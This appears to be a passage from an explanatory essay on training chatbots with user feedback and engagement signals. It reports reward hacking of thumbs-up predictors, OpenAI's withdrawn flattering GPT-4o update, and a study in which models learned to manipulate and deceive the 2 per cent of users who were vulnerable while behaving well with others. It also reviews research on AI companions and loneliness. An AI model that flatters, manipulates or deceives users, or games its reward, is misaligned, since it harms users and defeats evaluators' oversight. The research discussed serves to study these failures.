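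Retraining made the evaluators much more accurate. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched 60.8 per cent of the annotators' choices in that month's live chats, but only 50.3 per cent in October's and 50.0 per cent in November's, no better than guessing. After two months, it did slightly better on fixed conversations than on live chats. The evaluator retrained with November's data matched 62.8 per cent of November's choices. Training the generator on prompts from recent conversations instead of older ones also raised depth by 10.6 per cent.

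The team's models of users' behaviour predict signals such as whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. These predictions tracked the annotators' preferences well, but using them directly as rewards encouraged reward hacking. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to give clarifying questions low scores. Users also give a thumbs-up when they say thanks or good night at the end of a chat. Han and colleagues saw much the same with hearts. After version 12, the team used these predictions only to help choose training replies.

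### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-based reward, so it is a likely but unproven cause.

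The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

A live test of this kind is unlikely to detect flattery. If people give a thumbs-up to agreement, training on those ratings produces more agreement, and a test that counts thumbs-ups wrongly records an improvement. OpenAI had no separate test for flattery at the time, and has since said that it will block a launch over a behavioural problem even when the user tests look good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

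Flattery can also affect what people do after the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with a language model. Those who talked to a flattering model were less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because it mentioned the other person less often. They also rated its replies higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Companies normally judge chatbots by measures like these, so they could favour a flattering model even if it makes conflicts harder to settle.

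Training can also teach models to manipulate and deceive users, which is worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to do both. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

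Rare manipulation is hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of conversations involve manipulation, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none. The average rating would barely move even if every manipulated user gave a low rating, and they would probably give high ones. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often that happens in real products.

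### Are people better off for talking to it?

Irvine and colleagues argue for measuring engagement because people who enjoy talking to a chatbot will talk for longer and come back, so their behaviour is direct evidence that it works. The argument is stronger for chit-chat than elsewhere, because the conversation has no task to complete and enjoyment is much of the point. Measuring engagement also lets users decide what counts as a good conversation. Han and colleagues make a related point about annotators, whose guidelines may not match what ordinary people want from a chatbot.

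Some evidence suggests that people benefit from AI companions. Durham University Business School's press release *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* describes five studies with 1,447 participants. People who found their AI companion attentive and non-judgmental felt more accepted and more worthy of attention, and these feelings were associated with less loneliness. Moen's (2026) *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app maker's website, summarises experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person.

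A higher preference score may not mean a better conversation, because people can want something in the moment that does them no good later. *Position* (2026) argues that this problem is inherent in training on immediate preferences, and proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret or progress towards a person's goals. An evaluator given only the conversation so far has no information about these outcomes.

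Experiments lasting weeks have had less favourable results than the short ones. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-year students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did about as well as the journal and didn't make the students lonelier.

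Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and others for one. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. During the break, they also met more people and spent more time with them. But 84 per cent of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Their loneliness probably fell because they asked other people for help instead, so the study is weak evidence about whether engaging chit-chat is harmful.

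Studies that follow or survey existing users are harder to interpret, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Moen cites a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which more chatbot use and more loneliness each predicted the other. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), heavier use at the start had no direct link with later well-being. It did predict heavier use later, which was associated with slightly lower well-being, but these indirect effects were tiny (−0.02 to −0.03).

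A Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users suggests that the effect of chatbot use depends on the user. Fewer than 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but more than 80 per cent of the conversations participants shared involved emotional or social support, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). Heavy use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in. El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) adds that the problem was using chatbots as an emotional substitute for other people, and that heavy use was not always a bad sign.

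The two positions differ mainly over what time with a chatbot replaces. Someone awake with a frightened dog at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, so a long conversation is probably a good thing. The same conversation could be a loss for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend. Both people might give it a heart and return the next day, so counts of hearts and return visits can't distinguish the two cases.

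A company could get better evidence with little extra work. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of one chatbot that differed only in how strongly they were trained to earn hearts. Asking some of those users about their lives a month later would have tested whether a more engaging chatbot left them better or worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) uses suitable questionnaires on loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

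*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) introduces finer control over relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. A single number, applied to the model's internal activations, strengthens or weakens this behaviour. The study also distinguishes liking a chatbot from wanting to use it. If repeated use made people want to use the chatbot more but not like it more, retention would rise without people enjoying the conversations more.
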